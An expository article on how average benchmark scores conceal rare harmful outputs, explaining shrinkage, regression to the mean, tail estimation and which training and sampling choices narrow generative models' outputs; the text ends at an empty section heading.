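# Average scores and rare harmful outputs: what statistical shrinkage implies for evaluating generative models

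## What an average score leaves out

Generative models are computer systems that produce text, images or other material on request. The most widely used are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write responses to typed requests, or prompts. Developers and outside testers often compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and usually summarize the results as an average score.

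An average score reflects a model's typical performance fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how often the model does something very harmful, because a handful of terrible responses among thousands of good ones barely changes it. It also can't show whether a model still produces the full range of responses it should. A model whose responses are mostly similar and decent may well score higher than one whose responses vary widely.

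### From prompts to one number

An evaluator picks the prompts, and the model writes one or more responses to each. A grader then scores every response, and the evaluator averages the scores. The grader can be a person, a program that checks answers against a key, or another language model that follows a written scoring guide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) defines the mean score as the sum of the model's scores A(x) over all N prompts x, divided by N.

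A model's score depends on how the evaluator combines repeated tries. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will score about 10% on that problem when the evaluator averages over tries, but about 65% when the evaluator counts the problem as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators document this choice. It recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and it describes summary figures such as mean accuracy as "insufficient on their own". However, the guide deals mostly with tests of what a model can do, and tests of how often a model misbehaves are outside its scope.

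Two readers can also take the same average to measure different things. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Claims about the wider population are more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have been harder or easier.

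An average score also leaves out which topics the good marks came from. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, imagine a biology benchmark in which one branch supplies most of the questions. A model that is strong only in that branch will look good at biology as a whole. They examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. When they thinned out the over-represented topics, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, hardly moved, while scores on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, shifted substantially. Their concern is competence rather than harm, but an average hides a concentrated weakness in the same way whatever the grader is scoring.

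### Two distributions and their tails

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the response is complete. It may well write two different responses to the same prompt. Evaluators can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter, the temperature, to zero, but the international guide notes that some variation persists, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

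A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all its possible responses, for one prompt or over many. The probability of any kind of behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the transcripts that exhibit it (*PosteriorBench*, 2026). No one can list all the transcripts, so evaluators have to sample.

Prompts vary too, so an evaluator measures a rate over a stated population of inputs, called the prompt distribution. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes building one from real use by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's answer and having a candidate model write a new one. The share of bad answers then estimates the rate to expect after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the same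 method, motivates it by noting that most evaluations provide only limited evidence about how often undesired behaviour will occur once people are using the model.

Both sources of variation feed into the spread of scores, which statisticians measure by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. Wang uses a standard identity to separate them:

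total variance = variance between the prompts' expected scores + average variance among responses to the same prompt

Models with the same average score can differ in how much their accuracy varies between questions and how consistently they answer each one. At the extremes, a model could score 83% by always answering 83 questions in 100 correctly and always failing the other 17, or by having an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. NIST found a mild version of this contrast in a set of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

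A tail is a rare extreme of a distribution. In a distribution of scores, the lower tail holds the worst outputs and the upper tail holds the best. Bad outputs can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlucky sample on an ordinary prompt, and researchers have studied each cause separately.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models the same 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to extract banking details. They first collected a single response to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers then drew 10,000 random responses to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, although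 the two models had looked equally safe in the first test. These percentages don't measure how often either model answers harmfully, because a request counts the same whether 1 or 5,000 of its 10,000 responses were harmful.

The harm probability measures how often harmful outputs occur. It is the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt is harmful by a stated criterion. Averaging it over the prompt distribution gives an overall rate of harm, but this average also hides differences between prompts. If every prompt has a harm probability of 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. It is also 1 in 1,000 if one prompt in a hundred has a harm probability of 1 in 10 and the rest have none, but in that case a few users bear nearly all the risk.

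Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, took the opposite approach to Angell and colleagues by removing the randomness from the models' responses, so that each model's response depended only on the prompt. They looked for responses that ran to extreme length or fell into repetition, which are rare on ordinary prompts and do not show up in average-case testing. The estimated probabilities varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions. An estimate of a model's tail therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, scoring method and prompt distribution.

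### Shrinkage and regression to the mean

Writers on generative models often say that their output "regresses to the mean". The phrase mixes up two ideas that need separate names.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme noisy measurement to be less extreme when measured again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who on average do less spectacularly on the final even though they have not become less able. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* explains the effect with the equation Y = T + E, where Y is the observed score, T is the true score and E is a random error. Cases picked for a high Y tend to have a positive E, which does not carry over to the next measurement.

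Shrinkage is something a statistician does on purpose. It means pulling individual estimates towards a common centre in order to reduce their total error.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, includes a table of baseball results that shows both regression to the mean and shrinkage. Early in the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in 45 attempts, an average of .400 and the best of the 18 players in the table. He hit .346 over the rest of the season. That drop is regression to the mean, which occurs whether or not anyone calculates an estimate. His shrinkage estimate, calculated from the early results alone, was .294, much closer to the group average of .265. Shrinkage made the predictions far more accurate for the group as a whole, but it lowered Clemente's estimate too much because he really was an exceptional hitter. His shrunken estimate was off by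 .052, hardly better than his raw average, which was off by .054.

Shrinkage narrows the spread of a group, which regression to the mean does not do by itself. The 18 players' raw averages ran from .156 to .400, and the shrunken estimates only from .242 to .294. If someone had recorded another 45 attempts per player, the new raw averages would probably have spread about as widely as the old ones, with different players at the ends.

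Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean". In one test, they asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in an American survey. Given only each person's age, race and gender, it predicted essentially the same middling income for people with the same characteristics, and its predictions varied much less than the real incomes. By the definitions here, this is closer to shrinkage than to regression toward the mean, because nobody had picked out extreme cases and measured them again. It is harder to say how far the comparison holds for models that write text, since a language model usually produces a response rather than estimating an unknown number.

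### Models A, B and C

Three imaginary models make the problem concrete. A grader scores their responses on a scale where 10 is a disaster, 70 is decent and 95 is outstanding. Model A averages 70 with a standard deviation of 15. Model B averages 76 with a standard deviation of 8. Both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve. (The curve would put some of A's scores above 100, so the scale has to be open at the top.)

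Model C behaves like B except that one response in 1,000, at random, is a disaster that scores 10.

| Model | Average score | Responses below 40 | Responses above 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| B | 76 | about 3 in a million | 0.9% |
| C | 75.934 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Going from A to B raises the average score and thins both tails. The thinner lower tail is clearly an improvement. A score of 40 is two standard deviations below A's average but four and a half below B's, so a developer who could actually replace A with B would eliminate nearly all the bad responses. Anyone worried about narrow outputs should accept that a model can be both more uniform and safer.

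The figure "about 3 in a million" assumes that the bell curve holds for responses that hardly anyone has seen. C violates that assumption, but this barely changes its average. Each disaster scores 66 points less than a typical response, and one response in a thousand is a disaster, so the average falls by 66 ÷ 1,000 = 0.066 points.

An evaluator who samples 1,000 responses could not detect a change that small. The standard error, which measures how much a sample average typically differs from the true average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of responses. For C it is about 0.26 points, four times the drop. Real benchmarks are often noisier. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points.

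Reducing the standard error to 0.066 would take about 16,000 responses. Even an exact average would not show why a model scored lower than B. A model could also average 75.934 because every one of its responses was very slightly worse than B's, a difference no user would notice.

At a million responses a day, C would produce about 1,000 disasters daily, and its users would notice. Much rarer failures still add up. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query would produce about one harmful output a day, on average, at a million queries a day. C's failures are not hard to find by counting, since they are 200 times as common as the limit OpenAI gives for its replay method, about 1 in 200,000 messages.

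Whether C is safer than A depends on which outputs count as serious harm. C produces far fewer responses below 40 than A, but about thirty times as many that score 10 or less. A's scores follow a bell curve, and only about 32 in a million are that low. If a score of 39 means a clumsy answer and a score of 10 means a dangerous one, A is the safer model despite its lower average.

B also has a thinner upper tail, so A produces more than five times as many outstanding responses. This difference is unrelated to harm, and it may not matter at all for a customer-service system. But someone who generates 100 research ideas and keeps the best one should prefer A, because the best idea would score about 108 on average with A and about 96 with B.

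An evaluator needs different evidence to measure the rate of serious harm and tail coverage. The rate of serious harm can be measured for one model alone, by counting events that meet a stated criterion. Tail coverage is how much of the extreme or rare region of some reference set of outputs a model still produces, at roughly the right frequency, so the evaluator has to choose the reference first, perhaps human writing or an earlier model's outputs. B does very little harm but has lost much of A's upper tail, while another model could keep all of A's range and cause a disaster every thousand responses.

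## How shrinkage lowers total error and narrows the spread

The example of models A and B doesn't explain why a higher average score should come with thinner tails, but statistics has a well-understood case in which accuracy and narrowness go together. When someone estimates many quantities from noisy data, the estimates with the smallest total error are usually less spread out than the quantities themselves. Language models may or may not behave like such estimators, but for estimates the loss can be calculated exactly.

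### The James–Stein result

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate N unknown quantities and has one noisy measurement of each, z₁ to z_N. The noise is independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement. The expected squared error of each estimate is then 1, so the expected total is N, whatever the true values are.

In the mid-1950s Charles Stein proved that this can always be improved if there are at least three quantities. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula that does it:

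estimate of quantity i = (1 − (N − 2)/S) × zᵢ, where S = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_N²

The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, which normally pulls them all towards zero. (If S is very small, the factor turns negative, and statisticians replace it with zero.) The pull is strong when the measurements cluster near zero and weak when they lie far from it, because S is then large. If all the true values are zero, the expected total error is 2, however many values there are. It rises towards N, without reaching it, as the true values move away from zero.

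A statistician can shrink measurements towards any fixed centre, not just zero, or towards their average, as in the baseball example. Shrinking towards the average replaces N − 2 with N − 3 and requires at least four quantities.

Shrinkage works because noise spreads measurements out. The expected value of S is the sum of the squared true values plus N, so the measurements lie farther from the centre than the truth does, on average. That is so even with a single measurement, which makes it odd that the theorem needs three. The reason is that the statistician has to work out from the same data how hard to pull. Suppose the true values vary around zero with variance A. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives formulas for the expected errors, from which the gain and the cost follow:

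- Pulling by the ideal amount would reduce the total error by N/(A + 1).
- Having to estimate that amount adds back 2/(A + 1).

The net gain is (N − 2)/(A + 1), which is positive only when N is at least 3. With two quantities, the formula returns the measurements unchanged. With one or two quantities, any rule that has lower expected total error than the raw measurements for some true values has higher expected total error for others.

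The calculation with A averages over many possible sets of true values. The theorem is stronger because it holds for every set. It also doesn't require the quantities to be related. One player's hits have no effect on another's, yet using both players' results lowers the expected total error.

Some of the first people to hear the result suspected that it held only because the errors were squared, which puts no limit on how much one large error can count. James and Stein answered with an example in which large errors count for less, and a shrinking rule still did better. They also stated that the noise does not have to be normal.

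A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. The textbook chapter describes a simulation with ten quantities, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine quantities, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reports that with 18 quantities, the expected error for one of them can reach 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage.

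### Why the best estimates are less spread out

The James–Stein formula approximates the posterior mean, the average value of an unknown quantity given the data. No other estimate has a lower expected squared error, and the loss of spread follows from this property.

Write each true value as its posterior mean plus a leftover error. For any given data, the leftover error must average zero, because otherwise the statistician could improve the estimate by adding the average back. The leftover error is therefore uncorrelated with the posterior mean, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add up:

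variance of true values = variance of posterior means + average remaining uncertainty

This is the law of total variance, the same identity that Wang uses to separate differences between prompts from differences between responses. Rearranged, it gives the spread of the estimates:

variance of posterior means = variance of true values − average remaining uncertainty

The last term is also the expected squared error of the posterior mean, so the variance lost equals the error that remains. A different formula can't recover that variance without giving up some accuracy, but better data can. A perfect measurement loses no spread, while a worthless one gives every case the same posterior mean. All of this holds for any distribution with a finite variance, not just the bell curve.

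Raw measurements, by contrast, are more spread out than the true values. Their noise is unrelated to the true values, so the variance of the noise adds to the variance of the true values.

### A worked example with normal distributions

*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2026) illustrates the loss of spread with a simple example. The true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Signal and noise contribute equally to the measurements' variance of 2, so the best estimate of each true value is half its measurement. Halving the measurements divides their variance by four, so the estimates have variance 1/2, compared with 1 for the true values.

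The estimates have half the variance of the true values, but their tails shrink by much more than half. True values above 2 make up 2.3% of cases, while estimates above 2 make up only 0.23%, because an estimate exceeds 2 only when the measurement exceeds 4. The gap widens farther out: true values above 3 are about 120 times as common as estimates above 3.

Meanwhile the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. The improvement is uneven. If the true value is t and the noise is e, the measurement is t + e and the estimate is (t + e)/2, which misses by (e − t)/2. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

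expected squared error for a true value t = (t² + 1)/4

When the true value t is at the centre, the expected error is 0.25, a quarter of the raw measurement's error. It rises to 1, the same as the raw measurement's, when t² = 3, so shrinkage increases the expected error when t is above 1.73 or below −1.73, as it is in about 8% of cases. At t = 3, the expected error is 2.5.

Each estimate is still the best available to someone who knows only that one measurement. A case measured at 2 gets an estimate of 1, with about an 8% chance that its true value is above 2. Averaging these chances over all cases gives 2.3%, which is the correct share of cases with true values above 2. The tail shrinks only when someone counts the estimates above 2 instead of averaging the chances.

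### The 1970 batting averages

The same thing happens in real baseball data. Efron and Morris used players whom the *New York Times* had listed with exactly 45 at-bats early in the season. They wanted to include Roberto Clemente because an unusually good hitter would be a hard test for the method. The shrunken estimates below come from the textbook chapter, and the last column gives the number of at-bats behind each later average.

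| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season | Later at-bats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 | 367 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 | 426 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .285 | .276 | 521 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 | 275 |
| Berry | .311 | .275 | .273 | 418 |
| Spencer | .311 | .275 | .270 | 466 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .270 | .263 | 586 |
| L. Alvarado | .267 | .266 | .210 | 138 |
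| Santo | .244 | .261 | .269 | 510 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 | 200 |
| Unser | .222 | .256 | .264 | 277 |
| Williams | .222 | .256 | .256 | 270 |
| Scott | .222 | .256 | .303 | 435 |
| Petrocelli | .222 | .256 | .264 | 538 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 | 186 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .252 | .285 | 558 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 | 408 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 | 70 |

Six of the 18 players have early averages above .300. None of the shrunken estimates are that high, but three players averaged above .300 over the rest of the season. Similarly, eight early averages are below .230, compared with none of the shrunken estimates and four of the later averages. The standard deviation is .068 for the early averages, .014 for the shrunken estimates and .037 for the later averages.

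The raw averages predicted how many players would hit above .300 better than the shrunken averages did, but they were poor at predicting which ones. Of the six players who started above .300, only Clemente stayed there. The other two who later hit above .300, Munson and Scott, had started at .178 and .222.

Efron and Morris put the players' averages on a scale that makes the noise about equal for everyone. On that scale, shrinkage reduced the total squared error of the predictions from 17.56 to 5.01 and made the predictions for 15 of the 18 players more accurate.

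Most of that gain was possible without telling the players apart. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reports that predicting the group average, .265, for every player gave a mean squared error of 0.00135, compared with 0.00418 for the raw averages and 0.00120 for the James–Stein estimates. So predictions with no spread achieved about 95% of the improvement. A low total error is therefore very weak evidence that a set of estimates has kept the real differences.

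The later averages are also noisy measures of the players' true abilities. Alvis's .200, for example, rests on 70 at-bats and has a standard error of about .05. Subtracting the noise expected from each player's number of at-bats leaves a standard deviation of true ability of roughly .026. That is still nearly twice the spread of the shrunken estimates, but comparing them with the raw .037 exaggerates the loss of spread. Efron and Morris point out that the same noise makes shrinkage look less effective than it was, because it adds equally to the error of every method.

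Clemente's raw average and his shrunken estimate missed by almost the same amount, though people often cite his case as the great failure of shrinkage. On the transformed scale, the shrunken estimate is .290, which is very slightly worse than the raw average. The standard error of his later average is about .025, so these differences are not meaningful.

### Eddington's warning

Astronomers ran into the problem about 15 years before Stein's theorem. Arthur Eddington had introduced a formula for removing noise from measured parallaxes, the small apparent shifts in stars' positions that astronomers use to calculate their distances. In 1940, as Jaffe and colleagues recount, Eddington complained that the formula "is not infrequently employed in an illegitimate way". Astronomers were correcting each star's parallax and then treating the distribution of the corrected values as a better estimate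 of the true distribution. Eddington warned that the corrected distribution is too narrow by as much as the observed one is too wide.

With normal distributions, the ratio of the measurements' variance to the true variance equals the ratio of the true variance to the best estimates' variance. Let the true values have variance A and the noise variance V. The measurements then have variance A + V and the best estimates have variance A²/(A + V), so both ratios are (A + V)/A. In the worked example, the measurements have twice the true variance and the estimates have half.

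A histogram of shrunken estimates is still easy to misread. Jaffe and colleagues analyse a randomized marketing experiment in which some customers received a promotional email, and they estimate its effect on website visits in each customer segment. The shrunken estimates are positive for almost every segment, which suggests that the email works nearly everywhere. But when they estimate the distribution of true effects directly, a sizable fraction of it is negative. A histogram of pooled harm rates could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

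### Protecting exceptional cases

Efron (2010) concedes in *Rejoinder* that hardly anyone cares about forty-year-old batting averages, but shrinking "the Clemente of drugs" from .400 to .294 might seem less desirable. One remedy, called limited translation, is to cap how far shrinkage can move any single estimate.

In the textbook chapter's version, no estimate may move more than one standard error, or .066, from the raw average. Clemente's estimate becomes .334 instead of .294, and the full set of estimates loses only about 10% of the advantage of shrinkage. Efron and Morris also tried a tighter cap of about two-thirds of a standard error. It lowers the worst expected error for any one player from 4.6 times the unshrunken error to 1.52 times, and keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error.

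A cap limits how far shrinkage can move an extreme measurement, even when the measurement is extreme only because of bad luck. Munson was a good hitter who started badly, at .178. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the tighter cap held it at .218, and he went on to hit .316. His error was the largest in the set under every method, and it was larger with the cap than with full shrinkage.

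Another approach is to change the prior, which is the distribution the statistician assumes for the true values. Under a normal prior, very unusual true values are practically impossible, so the calculation attributes most of an extreme measurement's distance from the group to noise. It pulls every measurement in by the same proportion, however far out it lies. Pericchi and Perez use priors with heavier tails instead. With a double exponential prior, the pull levels off at a maximum. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the pull eventually fades as a measurement gets farther from the group.

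Their simplest Cauchy model raised Clemente's estimate from .290 to .314 and had a mean squared error 5% below that of the James–Stein estimates. Their most accurate model reduced the error by 7% but gave Clemente only .291, while another that was nearly as accurate gave him .309. These differences are small and come from 18 players in one season, and the normal priors did slightly better on two standard criteria for comparing models. The case for heavy tails rests less on this dataset than on the argument that a prior should allow for exceptional cases if they are a real possibility.

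### Restoring the spread

Caps and heavy-tailed priors protect individual cases, but they don't guarantee that the whole set of estimates has the right spread. Thomas Louis in 1984 and Malay Ghosh in 1992 developed constrained estimates, which correct the spread by moving the posterior means away from their average until their variance matches the estimated variance of the true values.

In the worked example, the posterior means have variance 1/2 and the true values have variance 1. Matching the true variance therefore requires multiplying the posterior means by the square root of 2, which makes each estimate about 0.707 times the measurement instead of 0.5 times.

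| | Variance | Share above 2 | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 1 | 2.3% | – |
| Raw measurements | 2 | 7.9% | 1 |
| Posterior means | 0.5 | 0.23% | 0.5 |
| Constrained estimates | 1 | 2.3% | 0.586 |

Giving the estimates the right variance raises the error from 0.5 to 0.586. By the formula of Jaffe and colleagues, the added error is the squared difference between the two standard deviations, here (1 − 0.707)² = 0.086. Error rises for cases near the centre but falls for extreme ones. For a true value of 3, the expected error falls from 2.5 to about 1.27.

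Jaffe and colleagues also prove that restoring the variance at most doubles the error. For a single kind of quantity, suppose the true values have variance 1 and the posterior means have standard deviation s. The error of the posterior means is 1 − s², which equals (1 − s)(1 + s). Stretching adds (1 − s)², which can't exceed the original error because 1 − s is never larger than 1 + s. The error nearly doubles only when the data are nearly uninformative, in which case the method takes almost identical estimates and spreads them out mostly according to noise.

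Shrinkage can change rankings when some measurements are noisier than others. Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure, 29% above expectation, had a standard error of 30 percentage points, and shrinkage reduced its figure to 3.5%. The next city, at 21% with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and became the highest. The order of the estimates depends on how much data each city had as well as on its rate.

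Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, looked for one set of estimates that would give good individual values, good ranks and a good histogram. No set can be the best at all three, so they proposed a compromise. The statistician first draws many plausible true values for each unit, given its data, and pools the draws to estimate the overall distribution. The statistician then calculates each unit's average rank across the draws and assigns evenly spaced quantiles from the pool in that order, with the highest quantile going to the unit with the highest average rank. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) applies the method to trial sites, with 5,000 draws for each.

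Lockwood, Castellano and Shear (2018), in *Flexible Bayesian Models for Inferences From Coarsened, Group-Level Achievement Data*, compared these methods on 3,200 simulated datasets of school test results. They knew the true group averages, which had a standard deviation of .48.

| Method | Standard deviation of estimates | Typical error for a group average | Error in slope against an outside variable |
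| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimates | .53 | .236 | .025 |
| Posterior means | .45 | .185 | .064 |
| Constrained estimates | .48 | .191 | .040 |
| Triple-goal estimates | .48 | .196 | .041 |

Both remedies restored the spread with a small loss of accuracy. The last column shows how well each set of estimates recovered the relationship between the group averages and a variable left out of the estimation. The direct estimates did this best, even though they were the worst at estimating the averages themselves, so the right choice depends on how the estimates will be used.

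Matching the variance is enough in the worked example because the mean and variance fully determine a normal distribution. Other distributions can share a mean and variance but differ in shape. In the marketing experiment, the estimated true effects fall into two groups, one clearly positive and one centred on zero. Stretching the estimates makes some of them negative but doesn't separate the groups.

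Jaffe and colleagues therefore also match the whole distribution of estimates to the estimated true distribution. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another efficiently, which here means minimizing the total squared distance that the estimates move. When each case has a single quantity, the estimates stay in order, so the highest posterior mean moves to the top of the estimated true distribution, the median moves to the median, and so on. This method recovers the two groups in the email data.

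The weak point is the estimate of the true distribution. With more noisy data, estimates of its variance improve fairly quickly, but estimates of its full shape improve only slowly, and a restored tail is no more reliable than the estimated shape it depends on.

Stretching the estimates restores the tail but adds no information about which individual cases belong in it. In the worked example, the constrained estimates put the correct share of cases, 2.3%, above 2, but only about a third of those cases have true values above 2.

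## Which steps narrow a generative model's outputs

Shrinkage narrows a set of estimates to minimize their total error. Whether a generative model's outputs narrow in a similar way depends on how its developers train it and how people draw outputs from it. Some steps narrow the outputs, while others leave the spread unchanged or increase it, and the steps that narrow don't all thin the same tail. Xie and Xie, by contrast, consider the narrowing inherent.

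### Predicted incomes and rewritten abstracts

Xie and Xie repeated their income test with more information about each person. They first added occupation to age, race and gender, and then added income in five earlier years. ChatGPT's predictions became more varied but were still pulled towards the middle.

Their second test used 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers. ChatGPT wrote new versions from the subject alone, from the title, from a summary, or from the full abstract with a request to refine it. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the abstracts within each set were. The less information ChatGPT had, the more alike its abstracts were, and only the refined versions were nearly as varied as the originals.

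*When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* gives two reasons why a generative model's outputs narrow. First, a model has a finite number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, so it has to simplify an endlessly varied world. Second, people tend to run models with settings that favour probable words. The journal version of the article (2026) bases the first reason on finite training data instead.

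### Best guesses and random draws

Asking a generative model for one prediction per person can narrow its outputs even if the model is perfect. Suppose a model represents the true distribution of incomes for every kind of person. The predictions that minimize expected squared error are posterior means, which vary less than the real incomes.

The same model could instead draw a random income from the distribution. Over the whole population, the draws would vary exactly as much as real incomes do, but they would be worse predictions. If the incomes of people with the same characteristics have variance V, predicting their average gives an expected squared error of V. A random draw doubles this to 2V, because it varies independently of the true income.

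Giving the model more information helps distinguish best guesses from random draws, because only the best guesses spread out as a result. Pooled random draws have the right spread however little information the model has. The predictions in the income test spread out with more information, and the model was prompted for a prediction, so they look like best guesses. They are therefore poor evidence that the model can't represent the variety of real incomes.

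Sampling one answer from a language model doesn't automatically give the best guess, either. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues found in *Regression Aware Inference with LLMs* that it can be a poor strategy when an error measure scores the result. They got better predictions by sampling several answers and using them to calculate the best single number for that measure.

The abstracts are stronger evidence, because ChatGPT wasn't asked for an average abstract. A faithful sampler given only the subjects would still write abstracts about as varied as the originals, but ChatGPT's were less varied. However, ChatGPT has been through several kinds of training, and the test can't show which of them caused the narrowing.

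### Training on log loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The usual training target is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the data, it splits into two parts:

average log loss = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

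The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are, and training can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the data's whole distribution, including its tails.

Suppose a continuation occurs 1% of the time. A model that assigns it a probability of 1% has an average loss of 0.056. The loss rises to 0.070 if the model assigns 0.1%, to 0.127 if it assigns 10%, and to infinity if it assigns zero.

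Log loss corrects the probabilities of very rare outputs only weakly, though. Making an output ten times too rare adds about 1.4 times its true probability to the loss. For a one-in-a-million output, that is 0.0000014, which larger errors can easily outweigh. A real model may therefore assign badly wrong probabilities to rare outputs, but log loss gives no reason to expect them always to be too low.

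Limited capacity doesn't have to narrow the outputs either. Suppose the data fall into two equal groups, centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model can only be a single bell curve. Log loss is lowest when the curve matches the data's mean of 0 and variance of 4.25. That curve puts 2.6% of its outputs above 4, compared with about 16 in a million of the data points. It also produces many outputs near 0, where there are hardly any data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training models on human preferences, calls this tendency to spread probability broadly, so as not to miss any major group, mode covering.

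Finite data are a similar case. A one-in-a-million output will be missing from many datasets of a million examples and too common in others, but its average frequency across datasets matches its true probability. So a model that faithfully copied its training data would miss some rare outputs but would not be biased against rare outputs in general.

### Low temperature and truncated sampling

The second reason that Xie and Xie give is much firmer. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

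new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely option.

Two other common settings exclude some tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table applies these settings to a choice among three tokens.

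| Setting | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, temperature alone raises the first option's probability to 97.8%. That exceeds the top-p threshold of 95%, so top-p removes the other two options if the software applies temperature first. Two of the experiments described below use these settings.

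The effect builds up over a response. If an unusual answer requires the model to pick the second option at three separate points, the probability of that answer is 0.09³, or about 1 in 1,400. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability is about 1 in a million.

These settings make improbable outputs rarer, which may be good or bad. A temperature of 0.5 makes the third option about 80 times rarer, whether it leads to a dangerous answer or an original idea. If the first option is the dangerous one, the setting makes dangerous answers more common. Unlike low temperature, truncation reduces some probabilities to exactly zero, so no amount of sampling at that setting will show what the model would do without it.

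### Generators with light-tailed noise

Many generators of images and numerical data work differently from language models. They start with random numbers, called latent variables, usually from a normal distribution, and a neural network turns these into an output. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that such a generator always has light tails. For any one direction in which the output can vary,

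chance of landing at least t from the average ≤ 2 × exp(−t²/C²)

where C is a constant that depends on the network and the noise. Normal noise hardly ever strays far from its centre, and a finite network can magnify a change in its input only by a limited factor. More training data or a larger network doesn't remove the limit. The theorem covers variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, the last of which turn noise into an output over many small steps.

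The theorem doesn't determine where the thinning begins, because C can be enormous. For diffusion models, C includes a product of factors, one for each step. A network could therefore, in principle, match a heavy tail over any range that matters in practice and fail to match it only beyond that range.

The failure came much sooner in the experiments. Tam and Dunson trained several adversarial networks and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. This distribution has such heavy tails that about 64 of the points should lie more than 100 units from the centre along any given coordinate. The generated points matched the middle of the distribution well but included no outliers. An adversarial network trained on 4,096 days of American stock-index returns reproduced the correlation between two indices, but the returns it generated were much more concentrated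 than the real ones.

This step thins both tails of the distribution, which means extreme values become rarer, not that good or bad outputs do. Someone simulating market crashes needs those extreme values. The result doesn't apply to language models that choose tokens from a list, because they don't generate outputs by stretching normally distributed noise.

### Training on a model's own output

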